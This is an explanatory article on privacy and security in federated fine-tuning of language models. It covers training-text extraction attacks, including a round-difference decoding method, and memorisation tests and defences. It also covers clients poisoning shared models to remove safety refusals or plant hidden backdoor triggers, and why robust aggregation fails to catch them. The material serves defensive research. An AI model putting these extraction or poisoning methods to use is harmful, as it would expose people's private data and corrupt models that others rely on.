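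Private text can be extracted from the finished model even if the text never leaves the client. Local training makes the client's text more probable, and the client sends that change to the server in its update. Averaging weakens the change. If one of four equally weighted clients moves a parameter by 0.8 and the others leave it alone, the shared parameter moves by 0.2. But the client's updates can move it further in the same direction in later rounds, and the server sends the resulting model to every client.

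In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded from tests that repeated averaging does not leave only general knowledge in the shared model, contrary to what some researchers had believed.

### Prompting a federated model for its training text

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models with four clients for 60 rounds, using each text only once to limit overfitting. In their main tests, they fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on the Enron emails. They also tested Gemma and Qwen models, and trained on Reddit comments and American court cases.

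The attacker is one of the clients. It receives the shared model in every round but never sees another client's update. It can try two things:

- *Unprompted generation.* The attacker gives the model only the marker that opens a text and lets it write 30 texts at random. The researchers compare each one with the most similar training text.
- *Completion.* The attacker already has the first 80% of a training text and asks the model for the rest. The researchers tried this in each round on 100 texts that clients had just used.

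They measure leakage with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the true ending is "call me at home tonight" and the model writes "call me at work tonight", four of the five words match and the score is 0.8. The table shows the completion results, with scores above 0.95 counted as near-perfect.

| Llama model | Average score, all rounds | Near-perfect, rounds 1–10 | Near-perfect, rounds 51–60 |
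|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.130 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.162 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.181 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 0.191 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Larger models leaked more, but the last column represents only 10 to 20 texts per model, out of 1,000 attempts over ten rounds. The 13-billion-parameter model also comes from the older Llama 2 family, so it differs from the others in more than size.

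The researchers then checked by hand for names, dates, web links, email addresses and phone or fax numbers. In the best-scoring 30% of completions, the final 8-billion-parameter model recovered 44 of 118 such details, or 37%. The same model recovered 14 of 84 after three rounds, and the final 1-billion-parameter model recovered 32 of 101. The share across all completions is probably lower.

Unprompted generation is more worrying because the attacker needs no prior knowledge. Four of the 30 texts that the final 8-billion-parameter model generated contained private details that exactly matched a training email. However, the Enron archive is full of automated messages. One published example is a stockbroker's order confirmation that follows a training email almost word for word but with a different date, price and number of shares. A high score can therefore mean that the model memorised a template,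 which is much less serious than memorising a secret.

### Comparing the model between rounds

A client can do better by keeping the shared model from the previous round. If the other clients have just trained on a phone number, its digits should have become more probable, even if they are not yet the model's first choice. Guo and colleagues' stronger attack therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen. It scores each likely token as

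p_new × exp((p_new − p_old) / τ)

where p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities before and after the round, and τ sets how much the change counts. The attacker then picks tokens in proportion to their scores.

Suppose that after "my extension is", the probability of "4" has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35 and that of "7" has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. The basic attack would pick "4" slightly more often than "7". With τ = 0.1, the score for "4" is 0.35 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.21, and the score for "7" is 0.30 × e², or about 2.2, so the attacker picks "7" about ten times as often as "4".

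This attack increased leakage by about 10% in unprompted generation. For completion with the 8-billion-parameter model, the increase is 13.4% in the paper's results section but 21.4% in its introduction. The attack added little leakage on Reddit comments, and Guo and colleagues think this is because the comments are short and varied, with few names. The attack is possible because federated training gives every member a new version of the model in each round, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

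Completion also assumes that the attacker already knows most of the text, which is plausible for a standard form or letter but not for most private messages. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker had only the first 30% of the text. Replacing about 40% of the words in the prompt with synonyms, while leaving names and numbers intact, sharply reduced the highest scores.

### Defences and what they cost

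Guo and colleagues judged a model's usefulness by its training loss. This is a reasonable measure of how well the model was learning, because each text was used once and the model had usually not seen it before its loss was measured. But memorised templates also lower the loss on later emails, so a defence that blocks memorisation will seem to reduce the model's usefulness somewhat more than it does.

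*Differential privacy* substantially reduced leakage in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models but also made them learn less well. The researchers clipped gradients to a size of 1 and tried noise multipliers from 0.01 to 0.8. Reducing the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.01 improved learning but let more text leak. They don't report ε, and a multiplier of 0.01 would give almost no formal privacy guarantee.

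*Limiting how far the model may move* had a similar effect. The researchers added to the loss a penalty that grew as the model's predictions diverged from the original model's. They tested two strengths on the 3-billion-parameter model, and the stronger one reduced leakage more but made it harder for the model to fit the data.

*Starting from a safety-aligned model* reduced leakage from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the model still leaked text, particularly under the stronger attack. The reduction may have occurred because an aligned model has learned to answer people instead of continuing documents. The researchers compared only leakage, so it is unknown whether starting from an aligned model also impaired learning.

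In training runs with rank-32 LoRA adapters, the two smallest models leaked little, but their loss stayed high. The 13-billion-parameter model began to leak soon after training started, and the 8-billion-parameter model began later.

### The earlier evidence that federated training helps

Guo and colleagues did not train a model centrally for comparison, so their results do not show whether federated training increases or reduces leakage. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020), Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues had made that comparison at Google with a next-word prediction model of 1.3 million parameters, and found that federated training reduced memorisation.

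They used *canaries*, which are made-up secrets planted in the training data. Each was a string of five random words, such as "gentle originally saml likewise notified". They planted 90 of them in posts from a programming forum, divided among 392,000 simulated users. Between 4 and 103 users shared each canary. They then ran two tests:

- *Ranking.* Given the canary's first word, does the model consider the other four more probable than any of 2 million random alternatives?
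- *Completion.* Given the first word, does the model produce the other four?

Researchers varied the training method and the arrangement of the data separately to find out which part of federated learning mattered. The ranges cover different batch sizes.

| Arrangement of the data | Training method | Canaries that passed ranking | Canaries that passed completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Central | 52–54 | 42–45 |
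| Shuffled | FedAvg | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Grouped by user | Central | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Grouped by user | FedAvg | 19–26 | 0–2 |

FedAvg reduced memorisation only when each user's own posts stayed together, as they do in a real federated system, and increased it when the data was shuffled. The models were about equally accurate.

Clipping the updates reduced memorisation further. With 5,000 users per round, it cut the number of canaries that passed ranking from 26 to 11, and none passed completion. Adding enough noise for ε = 18.8 made no further difference, with 12 passing ranking. When training stopped after a tenth of the usual time, no canary passed either test, with or without noise, but accuracy with noise fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. Clipping had not stopped Shrikanth and colleagues from reconstructing text from updates, so a measure that fails against one kind of attack can still help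 against another.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that planting more canaries can greatly increase memorisation, so the exact numbers measured on this planted text may not apply to real secrets.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Federated training can leak less private text than central training, but it doesn't eliminate leakage. In an experiment in *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), an attacker who had the openings of the clients' texts recovered less text word for word from federated models than from a centrally trained one, but more than from a model that had not trained on the data.

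The number of clients probably explains much of the difference in how serious the leakage looks. Thakkar and colleagues' most widely shared canaries belonged to one user in 5,000. In a round with 500 users, such a user would take part about once every ten rounds and contribute 1/500 of the average, whereas each client in a network of four equal clients contributes a quarter. Averaging therefore dilutes a rare secret far more in a phone network than in a group of hospitals.

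Guo and colleagues also tested much larger models than Thakkar and colleagues did. The smallest Llama model they tested had nearly 800 times as many parameters as Thakkar and colleagues' model, and the largest had 10,000 times as many. Larger models can generally store more rare details.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested large models with few clients. Three clients each trained on a different set of medical questions. The researchers mixed real medical records into these sets and repeated 30% of the records ten times. A record counted as memorised if the model, given up to 500 tokens of it, wrote the next 50 exactly.

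Federated models generally memorised less than centrally trained ones, as Thakkar and colleagues had found, but Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters memorised slightly more under federated training. Bossy and colleagues describe the memorisation rates in federated models as alarmingly high when clients trained all the parameters. Under those conditions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama memorised more than a 3-billion-parameter one, so memorisation did not always increase with model size.

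### How much LoRA reduces memorisation

In Bossy and colleagues' federated tests, training LoRA adapters instead of the full model reduced memorisation by up to ten times, with little loss of accuracy on medical questions. The effect depends heavily on the adapter's rank. They measured this by training the 3-billion-parameter Llama centrally:

| LoRA rank | Memorised, records included once | Memorised, records repeated ten times | Accuracy |
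|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Increasing the rank from 16 to 128 did not improve accuracy, but it increased memorisation of repeated records more than a hundredfold. The most accurate model, at rank 256, memorised almost half of the repeated records. At ranks of 64 and above, the model memorised repeated records about 70 to 90 times as often as records included once, which suggests that removing duplicates would greatly reduce memorisation. In a federated network, each hospital can remove its own duplicates, but finding a record that two hospitals both hold is harder because neither can see the other's data.

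Bossy and colleagues mention a possible explanation from Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, who showed that training a LoRA adapter is roughly equivalent to training with noisy gradients, with more noise at lower ranks. This resembles differential privacy, but without a chosen privacy budget.

Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced usefulness more than the other team found, perhaps because the two teams measured it differently. A model can answer many medical questions from what it learned in pretraining, so a small adapter may be enough. To predict a company's emails, it has to learn more new information.

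### Membership inference

An attacker who cannot extract a text may still be able to find out whether the model was trained on it. This attack, *membership inference*, needs a candidate text and checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text outside the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of an addiction clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals that the person was a patient.

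Thakkar and colleagues' ranking test works in much the same way. In their federated models, at most two canaries passed the completion test, but 19 to 26 ranked above 2 million alternatives. Someone who already suspected that one of those phrases was in the training data could have confirmed it, even if the model would not have produced the phrase.

Differential privacy limits membership inference because it bounds how much one person's data can change the model. Bossy and colleagues also cite evidence that LoRA makes these attacks harder.

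### When a trained model counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, its owner can share and run it without GDPR duties for the model itself. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

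The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that such models are always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so authorities have to judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests for every person in its training data:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
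2. The likelihood that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

Both tests take account of all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

These tests concern what people can get out of the model, so keeping the training data in separate hospitals does not satisfy them. The likelihood of leakage must be insignificant for each person, and a low average rate does not ensure that. Guo and colleagues' results would make it hard to claim that a model like theirs is anonymous, though its owner could argue that nobody is likely to have 80% of a private email. That argument is weaker if the model can produce private text without a prompt.

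The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. A model shared among hospitals falls between the two. Each hospital has the parameters and may have kept earlier versions, so the owner would need to consider attacks like the stronger one from Guo and colleagues.

The EDPB says authorities should look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. In a federated network, only the clients can document what was in their data, so the server's operator has to rely on what they report.

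A model that is not anonymous can still be lawful, but the GDPR applies to it, so the hospitals would need a legal basis for holding and using a model that contains other hospitals' patient data. If one hospital had no right to train on its records, the EDPB considers that this should not affect later use of a truly anonymous model. If personal data remains in the model, an organisation that deploys it should first check whether its developers processed the data lawfully.

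The EDPB has since drafted broader guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and is accepting comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion whose criteria the EDPB used in its opinion on AI models. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows a ruling by the EU's highest court, under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

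If authorities apply this reasoning to models, a federated model might count as anonymous for a member of the public who can only send it questions, but as personal data for a hospital that has its parameters, sixty earlier versions and records of some of the same patients.

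## Participants who deliberately train the model to give harmful answers

Clients in a federated network can poison the shared model as well as read it, and the server cannot inspect their data to prevent this. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes only the training data, and the ordinary client software computes the update. In *model poisoning*, the attacker also controls the software and can send the server any update they choose.

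Most early studies of poisoning dealt with attackers who wanted a classifier to make more mistakes. An attacker can also target a chat model's safety alignment, which in federated training depends partly on the clients' data. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which a few clients teach the shared model to comply with harmful requests. They built most of their experiments on OpenFedLLM, which four of them had also worked on.

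### The attack on safety alignment

An honest client trains on ordinary requests with helpful answers, and perhaps on harmful requests with refusals, while an attacker trains on harmful requests with answers that comply. Such data is easy to get because safety researchers publish datasets in which people have labelled harmful answers, so that developers can train models to avoid them. Ye and colleagues took some of their attack data from one of these datasets, BeaverTails, and generated the rest with an open model.

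The main experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had only been pretrained, so it had to learn when to refuse from the clients' data. Ten clients held 500 samples each. Seven were honest and had real conversations between people and chatbots, from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and the other three were attackers. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained a LoRA adapter for ten steps.

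There are 120 ways to pick three clients out of ten, and 35 of them include no attacker. A round therefore had about a 71% chance (1 − 35/120) of including at least one attacker. Attackers outnumbered honest clients in 22 of the 120 combinations, or about 18%.

Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test. The refusal score in the table is the percentage of answers that a simple text search recognised as refusals. The safety score is the percentage that a separate language model judged safe. Helpfulness is the model's score out of ten on the first turn of MT-Bench. Each cell gives the result without attackers, then with them.

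| Honest clients' data | Attackers' data | Refusal score | Safety score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 82.9 → 49.8 | 66.2 → 26.0 | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 82.9 → 43.3 | 66.2 → 11.4 | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 79.0 → 38.7 | 43.3 → 12.3 | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 79.0 → 30.6 | 43.3 → 5.8 | 4.75 → 4.40 |

The attack cut the safety score by 31 to 55 points and barely changed helpfulness, so a developer who tested only helpfulness would have missed it. The models weren't especially safe even without the attack. The one trained on WildChat gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests when every client was honest.

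Larger networks were just as vulnerable when the proportion of attackers stayed the same. With attackers making up 30% of clients, the safety score fell from 56.0 to 11.4 in a network of 50 clients and from 54.6 to 9.4 in a network of 100.

A smaller share of attackers also did substantial harm. With WildChat and BeaverTails, a single attacker among ten clients lowered the refusal score from 79.0 to 54.8, although the server picked that client in only about 30% of rounds. Two attackers lowered it to 36.2, three to 38.7 and four to 34.0. Three attackers presumably do at least as much damage as two, so chance seems to move these scores by at least a few points. Small differences between defences may also be due to chance.

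### Robust aggregation

FedAvg gives every update a weight based only on the client's sample count. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that ignores or weakens updates that look unlike the rest. The common rules work as follows:

- *Median.* For each parameter, the server takes the middle value. If three clients send changes of 1.0, 1.2 and 9.0, the average is about 3.7 but the median is 1.2.
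- *Trimmed mean.* For each parameter, the server drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- *Krum.* The server measures the distance between every pair of updates and keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them.
- *DnC.* The server finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it.
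- *FoolsGold.* The server gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, since one attacker may control them all.
- *Norm-bounding.* The server shrinks any update above a size limit. Gboard's clipping does the same thing for the sake of privacy.

Some of these rules reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on an image-recognition task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it discards all but one client's update in each round.

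Rules that compare updates assume that poisoned updates lie far from honest ones, according to *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023). This assumption is weaker when participants' data is heterogeneous, because honest updates then lie far from one another too.

Ye and colleagues tried the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and a reweighting rule called Residual against their attack. None recovered more than 5.4 points of the lost safety score, and in 11 of the 24 comparisons the defended model scored lower than the undefended one. The refusal score improved somewhat more, by 15 points in the best case, out of a loss of 48. (The abstract says that existing defences gained at most 4 points, which fits neither score.)

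### Why the attackers' updates looked normal

Ye and colleagues argue that their attack moves the model's parameters in a similar direction to honest training. Honest clients mostly train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and attackers train it to answer harmful requests the same way. The two groups therefore conflict much less than they would if attackers trained a classifier to label cats as dogs while honest clients trained it to label cats as cats.

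They checked this with six honest clients and four attackers, two clients per dataset. In the last round, they measured how closely each pair of updates pointed in the same direction. The attackers' updates did not form a visible group. Krum gave no weight to two honest clients, and FoolsGold, DnC and Residual also failed to pick out all the attackers.

The main experiments also put these rules at a disadvantage because each round combined only three updates. Two attackers are a majority in a round that small, and they can often determine the median. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires more than 2m + 2 updates in a round with m attackers, so even one attacker requires a round of at least five clients. The test with ten clients shows that small rounds were not the whole problem, but a network that combined all its members' updates in every round would be a fairer test of the rules.

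Norm-bounding would probably not have helped either, because an attacker who follows the normal training procedure on 500 samples should produce an update of roughly normal size.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

The server can apply Krum, the median and similar rules only if it sees each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), most protocols in use therefore protect either the clients from a curious server or the server from malicious clients, but not both.

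The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* explains why the two are hard to combine. Secure aggregation was designed for sums, because masks that cancel in a sum do not cancel when the server sorts values or compares distances. Researchers have found several partial solutions:

- *Range proofs.* Each client proves cryptographically that its hidden update is within a size limit. This makes norm-bounding possible, but the proofs take a lot of computation and communication.
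- *Repeated sums.* The server can approximate one kind of median by running secure aggregation a handful of times and adjusting the clients' weights in between.
- *Buckets.* The server sorts clients into groups, uses secure aggregation within each group and compares the group averages.
- *Two servers.* In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. The servers jointly compute the distances between updates. Neither can read an update unless they collude.
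- *Distances only.* The protocol in *ByzSecAgg* (2023) lets a single server learn the distances between updates, and the final sum, but nothing else about them.

Bucketing works well only when attackers are rare. With five clients per bucket, about five buckets in six contain at least one attacker if 30% of clients are attackers, but only one in 200 does if 0.1% are. Smaller buckets would be less likely to contain an attacker, but they would hide each client's update less well.

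None of these methods would solve the problem that Ye and colleagues found. They let the server compare distances without reading the updates, but comparing distances doesn't help much if the attackers' updates are no farther away than anyone else's.

Trusted hardware could remove the conflict between inspecting updates and keeping them private. A program inside a trusted execution environment can examine every client's update and release only the filtered result, so the server's operator never sees an individual update. This approach still requires a program that can tell attackers from honest clients.

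### Retraining the averaged model

In Ye and colleagues' own remedy, the server trains the averaged model a little further after the last round, using harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The ordinary requests are meant to keep the model from becoming less useful. The remedy doesn't try to identify attackers, and because the server needs only the averaged model, it is compatible with secure aggregation.

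They tested three sources for the training examples, which they call levels. At level 1, the server takes examples from an existing dataset. At level 2, it has a separate language model write them. At level 3, it has the attacked model write its own, with a reminder that a harmful request is unsafe and needs a safe response. The table gives the safety score followed by helpfulness.

| | LMSYS-Chat, attacked with BeaverTails | WildChat, attacked with generated data |
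|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 66.2 / 4.19 | 43.3 / 4.75 |
| Attacked, no remedy | 26.0 / 4.14 | 5.8 / 4.40 |
| Level 1: existing data | 44.2 / 4.11 | 13.3 / 4.61 |
| Level 2: another model | 84.2 / 4.23 | 72.5 / 4.13 |
| Level 3: the attacked model | 72.9 / 3.73 | 62.1 / 4.33 |

Levels 2 and 3 both made the model safer than it would have been with no attackers, even though in Level 3 the model had to generate its own refusals after being trained not to refuse. Level 1 restored much less of the model's safety, especially with WildChat.

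The remedy took little compute. It used 1,000 examples and 500 training steps, a sixth of the 3,000 steps the clients had taken between them over 100 rounds. Ye and colleagues ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. For level 3, they also tried stopping after 100, 200, 300 or 400 steps, and safety improved every time.

Level 2 did not reduce helpfulness with LMSYS-Chat, but with WildChat it left helpfulness 0.4 to 0.6 points below that of the model without attackers. Level 3 lowered helpfulness by 0.3 to 0.5 points in all four combinations of data. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, a common side effect of training on refusals.

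Retraining also improved models that nobody had attacked. With WildChat and only honest clients, level 2 raised the safety score from 43.3 to 74.6. A server could therefore retrain every model before release without knowing whether it had been attacked, which is a strong practical argument for the method. But most of the resulting safety then comes from the server's data, so whoever runs the server decides what the model should refuse, and the clients' own safety examples matter less.

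The server has to retrain the model again after any further federated training, because the attackers can resume their attack. Clients also receive the shared model during training, before the server has repaired it, so a hospital that put one of those versions into use would be running the attacked model.

### A classifier that checks each update

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, returned to identifying attackers and found that a server can learn to tell attackers' LoRA updates from honest ones. Before federated training begins, they simulate it with clients known to be honest or malicious and collect the updates. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the changes to one of the two adapter matrices in the model's first layer. The probe scores each new update from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be malicious.

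This is consistent with the test in which Ye and colleagues saw no group of attackers. They compared whole updates without labels showing which clients were malicious. A classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a small, consistent difference that hardly affects the overall distance between updates.

The server turns the probe's scores into a trust factor for each client and multiplies the client's usual FedAvg weight by it. If three clients with equal amounts of data have factors of 1, 1 and 0.2, their final weights are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. When the average factor in a round falls below 0.2, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model. Tao and colleagues calculate the factor in three ways:

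- *Step-level.* The probe checks the adapter after each of the client's ten local steps. The factor is roughly the share of steps that looked honest, with older rounds counting for less.
- *Client-level.* The probe checks only the final update in each round, and the server averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
- *Shadow-level.* The client trains a second adapter purely for the probe to examine. The server never adds it to the shared model. The factor is the share of honest-looking steps raised to the seventh power, so a client with two suspicious steps out of ten gets 0.8⁷, or about 0.21.

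The probe becomes less accurate over many rounds because normal updates change as the shared model does. The step-level and client-level methods therefore freeze each client's factor after 20 rounds. But the shadow adapter stays separate from the shared model, so the probe can keep checking it throughout training.

The table shows safety scores when honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and attackers trained on BeaverTails. Three of the ten clients were attackers, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

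| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attackers | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Best of seven older defences | 20.6 (Multi-Krum) | 67.1 (DnC) |
| Step-level | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| Client-level | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Shadow-level | 77.1 | 96.9 |

The shadow-level method kept both models as safe as they would have been without attackers. On Llama, when attackers made up 20% or 30% of the network, it recognised all of them and wrongly flagged no honest clients. When attackers made up 50%, it recognised at least 99% of them. The other two methods wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 18% of honest updates, depending on the data and the number of attackers.

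The earlier finding that robust aggregation fails also holds less strongly on Qwen. DnC recovered almost half of the lost safety on Qwen and beat both the step-level and client-level methods. It is unclear why these rules work better on Qwen than on Llama.

Each of the three methods added about five minutes to a training run of two hours and 35 minutes. The shadow-level method also doubled the memory needed, from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB, which is more than most consumer graphics cards have.

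The near-perfect detection rates come from favourable conditions. The probe learned from different samples of the same datasets that the attackers later used, so it may have learned to recognise BeaverTails more than harmful training in general. Every client must also start with the same random adapter values used to train the probe, and each new base model needs a new probe. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the last two limitations.

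An attacker could also cheat by modifying the client software, because the client trains the shadow adapter itself. The attacker could then train the shadow adapter on harmless data and the real adapter on harmful data. The experiments covered only attackers who swap their data and otherwise follow the procedure. The probe also needs each client's own update, so the server cannot combine it with ordinary secure aggregation. A network that adopted the probe would gain protection against poisoning but face a greater risk of gradient inversion.

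### Hidden triggers

An attacker can make poisoning harder to notice by planting a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain word or phrase, the *trigger*, appears. The model passes ordinary safety tests because the testers do not know the trigger.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, planted several kinds of backdoor in models trained by ten clients, up to four of them attackers. In a Llama 2 chat model trained with FedAvg, one backdoor produced hostile answers in 92% of cases with the trigger and 3% without it. Backdoors meant to make the model comply with harmful requests were less selective. The Llama model complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but also with 40% to 47% of those that did not. The attackers had mostly damaged its refusals in general, much as in Ye and colleagues' attack.

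Their defence looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Honest clients send varied updates because their data differ, while attackers who share a trigger push the model towards the same goal. The server links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and drops those that don't fit the majority pattern. Chen and colleagues report that this caught 95.5% of attackers and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest clients. They also state in the abstract that attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, but some results were higher, including 21% for one harmful-answer trigger on Llama.

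A lone attacker might escape this defence because no other attacker sends similar updates. The defence could also mistake honest clients for colluding attackers if their data is unusual in similar ways.

An outsider can plant a backdoor without joining the network by publishing poisoned text that honest clients then add to their own data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, with ten honest clients and question-answering data. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the trigger worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time, and at 2% it still worked more than 70% of the time. The trigger worked equally well whether it was an ordinary English word or a meaningless string of letters.

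Krum and a related rule called FreqFed blocked these backdoors almost completely when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. They failed above half because poisoned updates were then the norm. Zhao and colleagues call existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, which is too strong given how well these two worked when poisoned clients were a minority.

Other attacks change who does the poisoning or what the model learns. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that plants the backdoor itself, so checks on the clients would not prevent it. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train the model to refuse requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers or supporters of a political party. A safety test that counts refusals would not catch this, because the attack makes the model refuse more often. Preference training may be especially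 easy to corrupt. *FedDetox* (2026), which deals with clients who hold harmful text but mean no harm, cites a finding that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough.

### How many attackers are plausible

Many studies of poisoning, including most of Ye and colleagues' experiments, assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that this is unrealistic for phone networks. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They put the plausible limit at around 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and at 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone's software.

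Their argument is mainly about cost. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to get past Android's checks for tampering and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Someone who could take over that many phones would make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of phones more easily, but would probably have access to the server as well.

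Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at these lower levels on three classification tasks. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%, a large loss for a method they call "highly robust". With a robust aggregation rule, attacks by even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases.

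The argument is convincing for Gboard. In a round of 6,500 phones, 0.1% is six or seven attackers, and clipping limits how much each of them can contribute. Gboard's models also have no refusals to remove, because they only suggest words.

Institutional networks are so small that a single attacker can be a large share of the members. In a network of ten hospitals, one attacker is 10% of the participants, and in Ye and colleagues' test that share was enough to lower the refusal score by 24 points. The risk therefore depends on how likely it is that any member is malicious or has been hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered this unlikely for model poisoning, since members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. They also found that data poisoning did not work at all in institutional networks, even with plain averaging. That finding concerned attempts to make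 classifiers less accurate, and Ye and colleagues' results show that it doesn't extend to safety alignment.

A hospital has little reason to sabotage a model it wants to use, but an employee, a supplier of training data or an intruder could poison the hospital's data without its knowledge. The contract would help only after the attack. The risk is probably greatest in a network that anyone can join, where one person might register many clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator had already prevented such multiple registrations.

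A later paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on measuring the threat in percentages. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

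Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples again had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

A single attacker in Ye and colleagues' network had 500 samples, twice the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model in pretraining. If the success of an attack also depends on the number of poisoned samples in federated training, rather than their percentage, adding honest clients would protect a network much less than the falling percentage suggests. But Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, where every poisoned sample acts on the model directly. In a federated network, the server averages an attacker's update with the others, and as the network grows, the attacker's update gets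 less weight or the attacker takes part in fewer training rounds.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this dilution is real. When one of ten clients had 10% of its samples poisoned, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. But when half as much poisoned data as those four held was spread evenly over all ten clients, it worked more than 70% of the time. The number of clients with poisoned data therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

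Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them, but earlier studies disagree about whether safety training removes backdoors. Retraining like Ye and colleagues' might remove a backdoor, but it might not, because the server would not know which trigger to include in its examples.

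Ye and colleagues kept the attackers' share at 30% in their runs with 50 and 100 clients, so we can't tell from them whether the number of attackers or their share of clients matters more. A better test would keep one attacker with the same 500 samples and add honest clients until the model refused harmful requests again.

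## Harmful content in ordinary users' data

Private text contains abuse, hate speech and despair, but most of the people who write it don't intend to damage a model. Someone may forward a threatening message to a friend for advice, or write that they want to die. A developer fixing a program may keep examples of insecure code. A client that trains on this text passes what it learned to the other clients through the shared model. *FedDetox* calls this *unintended data poisoning*.

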